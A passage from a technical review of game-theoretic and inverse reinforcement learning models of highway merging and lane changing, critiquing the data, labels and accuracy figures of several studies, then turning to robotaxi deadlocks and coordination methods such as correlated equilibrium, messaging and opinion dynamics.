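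The 100 recorded merges come closer to such a test, because the replayed cars did not follow an equilibrium that the planner had chosen. The planner based on a potential game collided in six of them, more than any other planner. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to assume the other car will cooperate.

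## Learning payoffs from recorded driving and testing the predictions

Most of the models so far use payoff weights chosen by hand, and small changes to those weights could change which vehicle went first. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate the weights from recorded driving. It infers the payoffs that best explain what drivers did, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given known payoffs.

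Drivers' choices never completely determine their payoffs. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring payoffs ill-posed, because infinitely many payoff functions could explain the same choices. In the mixed equilibrium of the yielding game, the conflict vehicle yields with probability C/(C + Gₘ + D), where C is the crash loss, Gₘ the merging vehicle's gain from going first and D the loss when both hesitate. If 71 per cent of recorded conflict vehicles yield, C, Gₘ and D could be 10, 3 and 1, or 10, 3.5 and 0.5, or 100, 35 and 5.

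Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of these differences are harmless, since doubling every payoff never changes the best action. Others matter only in situations missing from the recordings. If nearly every recorded driver made room, a payoff function could fit the data and still be badly wrong about drivers who refuse.

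### Maximum likelihood and maximum entropy

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability of the recorded choices under a model with those weights. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the weights that make this probability as large as possible.

Suppose a conflict driver's payoff is a weight w times the distance to the merging vehicle two seconds later, in tens of metres. In the ramp example, when the merging vehicle goes, that distance is 1.3 if the conflict driver yields and 0.5 if not. If drivers err as in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with λ = 1, the probability of yielding is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8w)). If 75 of 100 recorded drivers yielded, the likelihood is highest at w = 1.37, where the predicted probability of yielding is also 75 per cent.

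Maximum-entropy IRL picks the action probabilities with the highest entropy among those that reproduce the average features of the recorded behaviour, where a feature is any measurement that enters the payoff. This choice assumes the least beyond the data. The resulting probabilities have the same exponential form as the QRE formula, with each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its payoff.

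The fitting proceeds in steps:

new weight = old weight + step size × (recorded average feature − model's average feature)

In the example, the recorded average distance is 0.75 × 1.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.10. With w = 0 the model yields half the time and its average is 0.90, so w has to rise. At w = 1.37 the averages agree and the process stops. Gleave and Toyer prove that, when the payoff is a weighted sum of features, this rule and maximum likelihood move the weights in the same direction. With the exponential form, a poor choice can also count as a random mistake, so one odd driver doesn't give the whole recording a probability of zero.

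When the result depends on chance or on someone else, the original maximum-entropy method wrongly gives a high probability to any path with a high payoff, even one that needs luck. In the running example, if the conflict vehicle yields half the time, the payoff is 3 or −10 for merging and −1 or 0 for waiting. The original method gives merging a 94 per cent probability because the lucky outcome dominates the sum. The causal version, which Gleave and Toyer recommend when outcomes are uncertain, compares the expected payoffs, −3.5 and −0.5, and gives merging 5 per cent. A QRE driver with λ = 1 would merge with the same probability.

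Learning payoffs from whole trajectories is difficult because a car could take too many paths to add up the payoffs of all of them. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead compares the human path with a limited set of candidate paths generated from the same starting state. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses knowledge of how vehicles move to choose better candidates. On recordings from the INTERACTION dataset, its method matched drivers' features and positions more closely than three other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, and gave a higher likelihood to paths held back for testing.

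In a game, the probability of each driver's actions depends on both drivers' payoffs, so the software has to solve the game again for every trial set of payoff weights, as in the two-level scheme of Liu and co-authors. According to Song, many inverse reinforcement learning studies of driving contain no equilibrium.

### Recovering payoffs that are already known

Researchers never learn a real driver's true payoffs, so they can check fitted weights directly only in simulation. In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) fixed the payoffs of a game in which each player goes or waits, generated choices from it, and tried to recover the payoffs with three methods.

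Two methods assume a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, suggests an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the suggestion. The older method adjusts the payoffs until the recorded frequencies satisfy this condition, and the newer one uses maximum likelihood. The third method assumes that each player repeatedly responds, with errors, to the other's last action. The simulated choices came from a correlated equilibrium. The table gives the average error in the weights, whose true values were 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6.

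| Method | 500 choices | 1,000 choices | 2,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium, older method | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 |
| Correlated equilibrium, maximum likelihood | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Responses to the last action | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 |

Guessing 0.5 for every weight would give an error of 0.15, and with 500 choices no method did much better. Only maximum likelihood with the right equilibrium improved steadily as the data grew.

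Aguirre Salazar and her co-authors then simulated drivers at an intersection without signals. When a hidden signal coordinated the drivers, maximum likelihood with a correlated equilibrium predicted 86.4 per cent of decisions, compared with 41.8 per cent for the older method. When nothing coordinated them, both methods fitted badly, and the model in which drivers respond to the last action predicted 72.6 per cent. The choice of equilibrium therefore affects the fitted payoffs, but a researcher with real recordings doesn't know which equilibrium, if any, the drivers were in.

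### The recordings

Three collections of recorded driving supply most of the data for the merging and lane-change models.

| Dataset | Where | Size |
|---|---|---|
| highD | Six sections of German motorway, each about 420 metres long | About 110,000 vehicle paths |
| exiD | Seven motorway entries and exits in Germany | 69,172 vehicles in more than 16 hours |
| NGSIM | US 101 and Interstate 80 in California | 45 minutes of traffic at each site |

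The figures for highD come from *DRIFT open dataset* (2025), which compares drone-filmed datasets. Song describes highD as covering 60 highway segments, presumably counting recordings instead of places. Sixty recordings at six places are much weaker evidence about other roads than recordings at 60 places would be.

Drones filmed both German datasets, with position errors below 10 centimetres. *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023) recommends exiD for studying merging because it covers more varied scenes than other datasets and comes with detailed maps. The paper uses only four of the seven exiD sites, leaving out one with two merges in a row, one where entering and leaving traffic mix, and one where the recording doesn't reach the end of the acceleration lane.

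The NGSIM data, from 2005, are noisier. Solernou and colleagues found crashes in the Interstate 80 data that never happened, because the processing had put some vehicles in the wrong place. Song notes that acceleration in the raw data also sometimes changes faster than a real car's can.

Errors in position grow when software turns positions into speeds and accelerations. At 25 frames a second, a single 10-centimetre error in position produces a speed error of 2.5 metres per second and distorts the acceleration far more. Researchers therefore smooth the paths first, so any label based on acceleration or jerk depends partly on the smoothing method.

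Drivers also behave differently from place to place. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* reports that 7.8 per cent of conflict vehicles within 60 metres of a merging vehicle changed lane in exiD, compared with 2.3 per cent in the researchers' own roadside recordings. A two-by-two game leaves out the conflict vehicle's option to change lane.

### How Huang and colleagues fit their game

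Huang and colleagues fitted their two-by-two game, whose payoffs reward distance, speed and room ahead, to 1,738 encounters from highD and exiD. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Find the end of the encounter, which is when software first puts the chance that the ramp vehicle will change lane above 50 per cent, provided no main-road vehicle has overtaken it.
2. Label what each vehicle is doing at every moment, 25 times a second, as yielding or not yielding.
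3. Start with a guess at the weights and solve the game for the probabilities of yielding, using the quadratic programme.
4. Compute the features that the game predicts and the features of the labelled behaviour.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and repeat until it is small.

This gives a separate set of four weights for every moment of every encounter. A planner on the road has no labels to fit, so Huang and colleagues also trained a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by probabilities. The network estimates the weights from the distances between the vehicles, their speeds and the room ahead. The planner then solves the game with those weights and takes the more probable action.

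The printed update rule subtracts the difference between observed and expected features, whereas the standard rule adds it. Subtracting would move the weight in the wrong direction in the one-weight example above, so the subtraction is probably a misprint.

The game itself contributes little to the prediction. The payoffs give each vehicle a dominant strategy, and from the formulas for predicted speed and distance, the conflict vehicle's better action is to yield when

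w₁/w₂ > v꜀tₙ/(vₙΔt).

Here w₁ weights the time gap to the merging vehicle, w₂ weights speed, v꜀ is the conflict vehicle's speed, Δt is the software's look-ahead time, and tₙ and vₙ are fixed reference values. The merging vehicle's speed, the distance between the cars and both accelerations cancel out. The printed distance formula gives twice the extra space from yielding that constant acceleration would give. If v꜀ and vₙ are both 25 metres per second and tₙ and Δt are both one second, the driver yields whenever w₁/w₂ is above 1. A moment labelled as yielding then shows only that the ratio was above 1, so it can't distinguish a ratio of 3 from one of 300.

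The predicted action depends almost entirely on the weights, so nearly all of the model's predictive ability comes from the Bayesian network. The network learns which traffic conditions go with yielding and outputs weights, which the game converts into an action. Comparing this model with a classifier trained to predict the labels directly from the same measurements would show whether the game improves the predictions.

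### What counts as yielding

The labels come from each vehicle's acceleration and jerk:

| Acceleration | Jerk | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Any | Yielding |
| Positive | Positive | Not yielding |
| Positive | Zero or negative | Yielding |

The last row is hard to defend. Suppose a conflict driver speeds up to shut the merging vehicle out, pressing the accelerator for a second and then easing off over the next second. The car gains speed throughout and never makes room, but the rule labels the second half as yielding. The rule also labels a driver as yielding for braking because the car ahead has braked, even if the driver hasn't noticed the merging vehicle.

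The rule also makes yielding the most common label. When a car holds a roughly steady speed, small fluctuations make its acceleration negative about half the time and positive but falling about another quarter of the time, so the car would count as yielding about 75 per cent of the time without reacting to anyone. The share may be lower for ramp vehicles, which speed up more than they slow down.

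### What the agreement figures mean

Huang and colleagues trained the network on 1,550 encounters and kept 188 for testing. They counted the moments when the model's action matched the label.

| Test | Encounters | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out encounters | 188 | 9,467 of 11,583 | 81.73% |
| highD only | 38 | 1,925 of 2,316 | 83.12% |
| Encounters in which behaviour changed | 145 | 6,913 of 8,964 | 77.12% |
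| Encounters in which it did not change, by subtraction | 43 | 2,554 of 2,619 | 97.5% |

The 43 encounters in which nothing changed raise the overall agreement figure considerably. The encounters where a driver switched between yielding and not yielding are a harder test, and agreement there was 77 per cent.

Huang and colleagues graph single encounters, and their game follows the labels more closely with learned weights than with fixed ones. They don't report an agreement rate for the fixed weights or the share of labels that are "yield". If that share is near 75 per cent, always predicting "yield" would do almost as well as the game on the harder encounters.

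Repeating the previous label would probably do better still. The changing encounters average 62 moments each, or about two and a half seconds. If the label changed four times in that period, repeating the last label would be right 93 per cent of the time. A vehicle could apply this rule because it can measure the other car's acceleration. But the game predicts only one moment ahead, and a merging vehicle needs to know what the other car will do over the next two or three seconds.

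The 11,583 moments are also not independent tests, because moments a twenty-fifth of a second apart are nearly identical. The effective sample size is closer to 188, the number of encounters.

The tests with real vehicles gave lower figures. Three people drove a Toyota Prius, a Buick GL8 and a BMW i3 on a motorway at about 80 km/h and changed lanes around one another. The researchers kept 13 usable lane changes, although they list 25 test sequences in their results. The game's action matched the labels 72.73 per cent of the time overall and 69.84 per cent of the time in the changing encounters. Huang and colleagues report no safety violations and suggest that the method could reduce collisions. But as they describe the tests, people drove the cars and the researchers compared the model's output with the drivers' behaviour. The absence of violations therefore reflects the skill of the drivers,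 who were also cooperating with one another.

The method reproduces most of the labels on data it was not trained on. It is unclear whether it predicts yielding, because the labels don't separate yielding from slowing down for other reasons, and a simple rule may reproduce them equally well.

### Song's test on close cut-ins

Song studied a narrower decision, whether a driver will cut in between two cars in the next lane. An encounter qualifies if three conditions hold for at least a second:

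- the gap between the two cars is between 1.0 and 4.5 seconds long
- the driver's speed differs from that of the rear car by 0.9 to 8.9 metres per second
- the driver is level with the gap.

An example counts as a cut-in if the driver changes lane within the next three seconds, and otherwise as a stay. At 25 metres per second, a gap of 4.5 seconds is more than 110 metres, so the set also includes lane changes that are not aggressive.

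The model is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in which the driver who may cut in moves first. Song fitted four versions to the highD dataset by maximum likelihood. The base version uses current measurements, such as safety, comfort and speed gained. The enhanced version adds yes-or-no features, such as whether a gap is dangerous. The advanced version adds averages and trends over the previous half-second, and the hybrid adds short simulations with the Intelligent Driver Model.

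Because cut-ins made up 21.5 per cent of the cases, Song reports precision, the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall, the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted. Song compares the four versions with a QRE model that uses hand-designed payoffs, from *Modeling bounded rationality in discretionary lane change with the quantal response equilibrium* (2022). Wang, Li and colleagues, who developed that model, had reported over 91.5 per cent accuracy on NGSIM data.

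The next table converts Song's figures into counts for 1,000 typical cases, 215 of which are cut-ins. The number of false alarms follows from the precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Cut-ins found | False alarms | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "stay" | none | 0% | 0 | 0 | 78.5% |
| Base | 46.7% | 33.4% | 72 | 82 | 75.1% |
| Enhanced | 51.0% | 24.0% | 52 | 50 | 76.4% |
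| Advanced | 42.0% | 49.0% | 105 | 145 | 72.1% |
| Hybrid | 5.3% | 26.0% | 56 | 999 | 66.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.4% | 39.0% | 84 | 1,822 | 59.8% |

Predicting "stay" every time has a higher accuracy than any model. Song acknowledges this and argues that a model has to accept false alarms to catch any cut-ins at all. That is a fair reason not to judge the models by accuracy, and the advanced version does catch about half the cut-ins. (The accuracies do not quite agree with the other columns, which would put the enhanced version at about 79 per cent, roughly level with the simple rule.)

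Song also reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It is 0.45 for the advanced version, 0.39 for the base version and 0.33 for the enhanced version. Predicting a cut-in every time would score 0.35, which only the base and advanced versions beat.

### An impossible benchmark

Song compares a best precision of 51.0 per cent with 4.4 per cent for the model of Wang and colleagues, and presents the difference as an elevenfold improvement. The 4.4 per cent figure cannot be right for this test. The model finds 39 per cent of the cut-ins, so a precision of 4.4 per cent would require 1,822 false alarms, but only 785 of the 1,000 cases are stays. Even if the model wrongly predicted a cut-in for every stay, its precision would be 9.7 per cent. The hybrid version's 5.3 per cent is impossible for the same reason.

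One explanation is that Song scored these two models on a different mix of cases. If only about 3 per cent of cases were cut-ins, the 4.4 per cent precision would fit the reported recall for cut-ins and stays, but the 59.8 per cent accuracy still would not. The elevenfold improvement therefore cannot be accepted as reported.

The comparison would be hard to interpret even with correct figures. Song says that every model was fitted to highD but describes the fitting only for the IRL versions. Wang and colleagues designed their model for lane changes in general, and Song tested it on a narrower set of them. Its low score may show that it transfers badly to a new country and a new kind of lane change, but it does not show that learned payoffs are better than hand-designed ones.

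### A game that reduces to one driver

In the base, enhanced and advanced versions, Song makes the simplifying assumption that the payoff for cutting in does not depend on the rear driver's response. The enhanced and advanced versions give the rear driver separate payoffs for yielding and holding position, but changing them would not change the predicted chance of a cut-in. The weights in those payoffs therefore cannot be estimated from data on cut-ins, and the rear driver's strategic behaviour cannot explain why one version predicts better than another. The results of these three versions are evidence about which features matter, but they do not test the game theory.

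Song also interprets the fitted weights as drivers' priorities. In the base version, the weights on safety when cutting in and on comfort and efficiency when staying are all 2.000. But Song limited every weight to between −2 and 2 to prevent overfitting, so these three are at the upper limit. Without the limit, they would have been higher, by an unknown amount.

Another concern is that Song may have tested the models partly on drivers who also appeared in the training data. The study describes each case as a whole encounter, but the training and test sets together contain 880,545 samples. With about 110,000 vehicle paths in highD, that would mean eight such encounters per vehicle within 420 metres. The samples are therefore probably separate moments, and moments from one encounter could have landed in both sets.

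### What a fair test needs

A fair test would keep all the data from each encounter in either the training set or the test set, and would test the model on sites left out of training. Kang and Rakha tested their repeated game on the 15 minutes that followed their training data on the same road, and Arbis and Dixit randomly split encounters from a single ramp. Neither test shows how well a model would perform at other sites. With exiD, a researcher could fit a model on six sites, test it on the seventh, and repeat this for each site.

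Kang and Rakha's game had predicted about 86 per cent of drivers' decisions on US 101, but in simulations by Solernou and colleagues its safety depended on the site. It caused almost no crashes on a simulated Interstate 80, but about 226 lane-changing crashes an hour on a road with a 40-metre acceleration lane and heavy traffic. Solernou and colleagues distinguish between fitting a model to a dataset and generating traffic with it, and a model that fits the data well can still generate traffic badly.

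Predictions of rare outcomes need to be scored separately from overall accuracy. In the roadside recordings where 2.3 per cent of conflict vehicles changed lane, a model that never predicts a lane change is 97.7 per cent accurate but misses every lane change. Precision depends on how common the outcome is, so it can be compared between studies only when they have a similar mix of cases.

Predicted probabilities need to be calibrated, so that outcomes given a probability of 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure this. In the uncoordinated traffic that Aguirre Salazar and her co-authors simulated, two versions of the same model were both 72.6 per cent accurate, but the probabilities from the version with a fitted rationality parameter matched the observed frequencies more closely.

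Song gave extra weight to cut-ins during fitting, and the resulting probabilities are often higher than the actual frequencies. This error is tolerable in a warning system, but not in a planner that multiplies probabilities by payoffs. In the running example, the merging vehicle should go if the probability that the other driver yields is above 0.71. If the software estimates 0.80 and the true figure is 0.60, it merges with an expected payoff of −2.2, whereas waiting would have given −0.6.

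The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Better calibration lowers the score. With Song's mix of cases, predicting 21.5 per cent every time would score 0.169, so a useful model has to score lower.

Finally, tests of a game should include a model that is not game-theoretic. Solernou and colleagues included the Gipps model, which came closer than any of the three games to the recorded number of merges in two of three periods on Interstate 80. A better comparison for a game with learned payoffs would be a one-driver model with the same features, fitted to the same encounters. The comparison should focus on encounters in which the starting positions and speeds leave the order open, because both models will predict the same order when one car is already well ahead.

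## Encounters with and between autonomous vehicles

Nearly all the recordings used in these tests show only human drivers, so researchers cannot learn from them how people treat an autonomous vehicle or what happens when two autonomous vehicles compete for the same gap.

### Waymo's vehicles among human drivers

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its vehicles' recordings of their own motion and the surrounding traffic. Of the 7,636 lane changes that Chung and colleagues extracted from these recordings, 5,397 were between two human drivers. In another 1,706, a human driver moved in ahead of a Waymo vehicle, and in the remaining 533, a Waymo vehicle moved in ahead of a human driver.

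Chung and colleagues sorted the vehicles' behaviour with k-means clustering, which divides cases into a chosen number of groups by placing each case in the group whose average it most resembles. They grouped merging vehicles by ten measurements, such as how long the lane change took and how sharply the vehicle crossed the line, and conflict vehicles by four, all based on speed and acceleration. They chose two groups for each role and called the gentler one cooperative and the other defective.

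| Average in each group | Cooperative | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Merging vehicle, duration of lane change | 4.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Merging vehicle, change of speed | −0.2 m/s | +1.4 m/s |
| Conflict vehicle, change of speed | −5.0 m/s | +1.5 m/s |
| Conflict vehicle, hardest braking | 3.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |

By this measure, Waymo's vehicles were more cooperative than human drivers in both roles. Among merging vehicles, 69.0 per cent of Waymo's were cooperative, compared with 57.9 per cent of those driven by people. Among conflict vehicles, the shares were 33.1 and 26.1 per cent. Human conflict drivers were cooperative 32.5 per cent of the time when a Waymo vehicle moved in ahead of them, and 25.5 per cent of the time when a human driver did. People may be more patient with robotaxis, or Waymo's software may choose different moments to change lanes.

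Chung and colleagues then fitted a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) model that predicts the labels from eleven measurements taken before the lane change. The model has a separate rationality parameter λ for each role and type of opponent.

| λ | Autonomous, facing a human | Human, facing an autonomous vehicle | Human, facing a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging vehicle | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| Conflict vehicle | 2.18 | 2.35 | 1.87 |

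They conclude that autonomous vehicles behave more predictably than people, and that people behave more predictably towards autonomous vehicles than towards each other. These estimates are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. A QRE cannot separate λ from the scale of the payoffs. The fitting procedure also penalises large payoff weights, so it should favour the largest λ it allows, which is 10. All six estimates are far below 10, presumably because the search stopped early, so the differences between them may be due more to the search than to the drivers.

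The model predicts individual encounters moderately well. Its macro F1 score, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four combinations of labels, was 0.48 on encounters held back for testing. Judging from the reported figures, it predicted the right combination about 53 per cent of the time. Always predicting the most common combination, a gentle lane change ahead of a conflict vehicle that did not make room, would have been right 40 per cent of the time.

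### Why Chicken hardly appears in these data

In a social dilemma, a player may defect out of greed, because defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating, or out of fear, because cooperating with a defector gives a lower payoff than defecting. The prisoner's dilemma involves both motives, the stag hunt only fear, and Chicken only greed. Although the yielding game closely resembles Chicken, Chung and colleagues found that Chicken accounted for only 4 of the social dilemmas for merging vehicles (about 4 per cent of events) and 54 of those for conflict vehicles (about 11 per cent).

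The choice of events explains part of the difference. The sample includes only successful lane changes, so all 7,636 events belong in the one cell of the yielding game where the merging vehicle goes and the conflict vehicle lets it in. The sample leaves out attempts that failed because the conflict vehicle held its place, and Chung and colleagues recommend studying them.

The labels explain more of it. They describe how smoothly the two vehicles drove within that one cell, so "both defect" means a brisk lane change ahead of a car that did not make room. This was routine, occurring in 2,476 events, about a third of the total. Chicken, however, depends on mutual defection being a disaster, and in the yielding game "neither yields" means a collision or a violent escape from one.

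The study also infers payoffs from drivers' choices, which is a problem because those choices don't reveal every payoff it needs. They can show which of a driver's own two actions has the higher payoff, given what the other driver does, but not how much the driver gains when the other driver cooperates, because the driver doesn't control that. The test for a social dilemma needs this quantity because it depends on whether mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection.

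Chung and colleagues print the payoffs for one event between two human drivers. The conflict driver's payoffs, rounded, are these:

| | Conflict vehicle cooperates | Conflict vehicle defects |
|---|---|---|
| Merging vehicle cooperates | −1.96 | −1.94 |
| Merging vehicle defects | 2.08 | 0 |

As printed, this game is not a social dilemma, because mutual cooperation has a lower payoff than mutual defection. Adding 5 to both numbers in the top row gives 3.04 and 3.06, and the game becomes Chicken. The conflict driver's better action in each row stays the same, so the model predicts the same behaviour and fits the recordings equally well. Only the mild penalty on large weights makes the fitting procedure favour one version. The 4 and 11 per cent figures, and the rarity of Chicken, therefore depend partly on payoffs that the recordings cannot determine, so they are not good evidence against the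 yielding game.

### When robotaxis meet

The Waymo data contain no lane change between two autonomous vehicles. To simulate future traffic, Chung and colleagues therefore assumed that an autonomous vehicle has the same payoffs whether it faces a human driver or another autonomous vehicle, which they call a strong assumption. In their simulation, 400 vehicles on a grid repeatedly play against their neighbours and tend to copy more successful neighbours of their own type. Overall cooperation rose over time whether autonomous vehicles made up 20, 50 or 80 per cent of traffic. At 80 per cent, about 64 per cent of encounters would be between two autonomous vehicles, so that result depends mostly on the assumed payoffs.

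Bystanders have filmed encounters between robotaxis, usually because the vehicles got stuck. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* shows three Waymo vehicles blocking a dead-end street on 6 December 2025. Two appear to have touched, and the third, coming the other way, had stopped. A Waymo employee came to the scene.

In October 2026, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox got stuck on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but repeated attempts did not clear the street (快科技, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026). The three companies' software systems had no way to negotiate with one another. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, points out that developers trained these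 vehicles to cope with erratic people, but the vehicles now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. About a week later, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, 2026).

These standoffs happened at low speed, so they provide little evidence about merging at 20 metres per second. People rarely film encounters that go smoothly, so nobody can estimate from the videos how often robotaxis deadlock.

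*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one deadlock in more detail. It occurred in a test of two autonomous vehicles, both running a start-up's commercial software, against one human driver at a junction without signals. All three vehicles accelerated for about eight seconds, then braked abruptly as they came close to each other. The human driver left first. Both autonomous vehicles stayed where they were until their safety drivers took over, about 24 and 35 seconds into the test. This outcome corresponds to the cell in which both vehicles yield, and the running example's loss of 1 for that cell looks too small for a delay this long.

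### Identical planners

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, distinguish two causes of coordination failure between autonomous vehicles. Vehicles with different software may each choose a sensible order of passage, but not the same one. Vehicles with identical software may be unable to take different roles, because two of them facing each other in exactly mirrored positions receive the same inputs and, if neither randomises, choose the same action. Qi and colleagues cite reports of vehicles from a single company blocking one another at narrow junctions and in car parks.

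In a merge, the two vehicles are not in symmetrical positions, because only one is running out of lane. If both run the same program on the same measurements, they find the same equilibrium and choose compatible actions. In practice, each vehicle has its own sensors, so their measurements differ. Suppose both use the rule that whoever is projected to reach the merge point first goes first, and each measures the lead with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1 metre. Both would then go in 25 per cent of exact ties, in 13 per cent of encounters where the true lead is 1 metre, and in about 0.1 per cent where it is 3 metres. Shared software therefore prevents most conflicts when one vehicle is well ahead, but leaves close encounters nearly as dangerous as before.

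### Shared signals and correlated equilibrium

The close cases need something that both vehicles observe in the same way. One solution is the correlated equilibrium, the shared-signal equilibrium that Aguirre Salazar and her co-authors fitted to simulated drivers. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced it in the 1970s. Let μ(a, b) be the probability that the signal recommends a to the merging vehicle and b to the conflict vehicle. Neither vehicle may gain by disobeying. For the merging vehicle, whose payoff is U₁, this means that for every recommended action a and every alternative x,

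Σ_b μ(a, b) · [U₁(a, b) − U₁(x, b)] ≥ 0,

and the conflict vehicle's payoffs must satisfy the matching condition. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which one vehicle's recommendation carries no information about the other's.

In the running example, suppose the signal picks each pure equilibrium half the time. When the signal is for the merging vehicle to go, the conflict vehicle is signalled to yield, so the merging vehicle gets 3 by going and −1 by waiting. When the signal is for it to wait, it gets 0 by waiting and −10 by going. The conflict vehicle also does best to obey. The merging vehicle's average payoff is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, and the conflict vehicle's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, compared with −0.71 and −0.77 in the mixed equilibrium, where the vehicles randomise independently. The signal prevents all collisions and mutual waiting, and lets each vehicle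 go first half the time.

Suppose the signal sometimes gives both vehicles the same instruction, telling both to go as often as it tells both to yield. Both still do best to obey as long as this happens in no more than 3 of 13 encounters, or 23 per cent. If the crash loss is 100 instead of 10, the limit falls to about 3 per cent.

A convention can produce the same result without any device. If the vehicle that is ahead always goes first, and each vehicle is ahead in half of its encounters, the average payoffs are again 1.5 and 1.0. Drivers already use such conventions, including priority for the main road. But a convention works only if both vehicles follow it and can detect which of them has priority, and a robotaxi in Austin may encounter another company's vehicle that uses a different convention.

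### Messages between vehicles

Vehicles that exchange messages can agree directly on which goes first. Fang and colleagues cite a standard from the engineering organisation SAE that defines four levels of cooperation: sharing state, sharing intent, seeking agreement, and following instructions. Each level solves a different part of the yielding game.

In the example of the uncertain lead, sharing state (position and speed) would give both vehicles the same numbers, so their common rule would produce the same answer. It would not help two vehicles with different rules. A vehicle could also win a close contest by reporting itself two metres farther ahead than it is, so the receiver should check messages against its own sensors.

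Sharing intent means announcing a choice, such as "I am going first". In the running example, a vehicle has no reason to go back on this announcement, because if the other vehicle yields in response, going is the better action. However, both vehicles prefer to go first and may announce it at the same moment. Seeking agreement solves this by requiring one vehicle to propose an order and the other to accept it. When vehicles follow instructions, a controller outside both vehicles makes the choice.

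Qi and colleagues object that messages can arrive late and that companies may interpret them differently. A planner that relies on messages also needs another method for human drivers, who send none.

### Breaking the tie without messages

Qi and colleagues propose that each vehicle keep both orders open and settle on one while watching the other. Its planner stores a number z, called an opinion, which is positive when the vehicle leans towards one role and negative when it leans towards the other. In their simplest example, the first vehicle's opinion changes according to

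dz₁/dt = −3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂)),

and the second vehicle follows the same equation with the two opinions exchanged. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The first term pulls an opinion back towards zero, and the second pushes it away from the other vehicle's opinion.

If the two opinions differ at all, the second term outweighs the first and the difference grows. With time in seconds, a difference of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 0.6 seconds. One opinion settles near 1 and the other near −1, so the vehicles take opposite roles. Exactly equal opinions stay equal, so vehicles with identical software and identical inputs would still act identically. The method works because real inputs always differ slightly.

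When vehicles don't exchange messages, each has to estimate the other's opinion on who should go first from its motion. In a simulated on-ramp merge, the merging vehicle works out the other's speed from the distance it covers in a short time. It treats a speed in the upper half of the possible range as a sign that the other wants to go first, and a lower speed as a sign that it is willing to yield. The merging vehicle then picks a speed that leaves a safe gap for any speed the other might choose within the same half of the range.

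Qi and colleagues ran 100 trials against vehicles that held a random constant speed and 100 against vehicles that used the same method with a random initial preference, and every merge was safe. However, the simulated vehicles can change speed instantly, and the mathematical guarantee covers only opponents that will accept one of the workable merging orders. Both vehicles must also share a definition of which behaviour means going first. Qi and colleagues compare this shared definition to the conventions that drivers learn from experience. The method therefore still depends on a convention, though a looser one than a fixed priority.

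Not fixing priority in advance can be an advantage. Qi and colleagues also tested two robot arms that had to cross the same space above a table. The arms completed the task in all 20 trials with the opinion method and in 11 of 20 when one arm always had priority. With a fixed priority, the other arm kept waiting even when the arm with priority could not move.

### What the quantum game correlates

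Quantum game theory lets players' choices be entangled. Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi (2026) apply it to merging in *Multi-Player, Multi-Strategy Quantum Game Model…*. Their software runs on an ordinary computer in the merging vehicle, so the vehicles' choices are not physically entangled. It first looks for a dominant strategy and then for a single pure equilibrium. If it finds neither, it simulates a small quantum circuit to get a probability for each cell of the payoff table. It then multiplies each payoff by its cell's probability, adds up the results for each action and chooses the action with the higher total.

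The circuit's inputs are fixed settings that Essalmi and colleagues selected because they performed best. They do not come from watching the other vehicle. The probabilities that follow from the published settings are these:

| Version | Probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, maximum entanglement | 1 for "merge" and "accelerate" | Always merges |
| Two vehicles, no entanglement | 0.5 for "merge" and "accelerate", 0.5 for "merge" and "decelerate" | Always merges |
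| Three vehicles, partial entanglement | 0.75 for "merge", whatever the others do | Merges unless waiting pays more than three times as much |

Payoffs in the model lie between 0 and 1, so with two vehicles the total for waiting is always zero and the merging vehicle never chooses to wait. The merging vehicle's action doesn't depend on the other vehicles' actions in any of these cases, so the circuit creates no correlation between their actions. The other vehicles don't receive the result either, so it can't serve as a shared signal.

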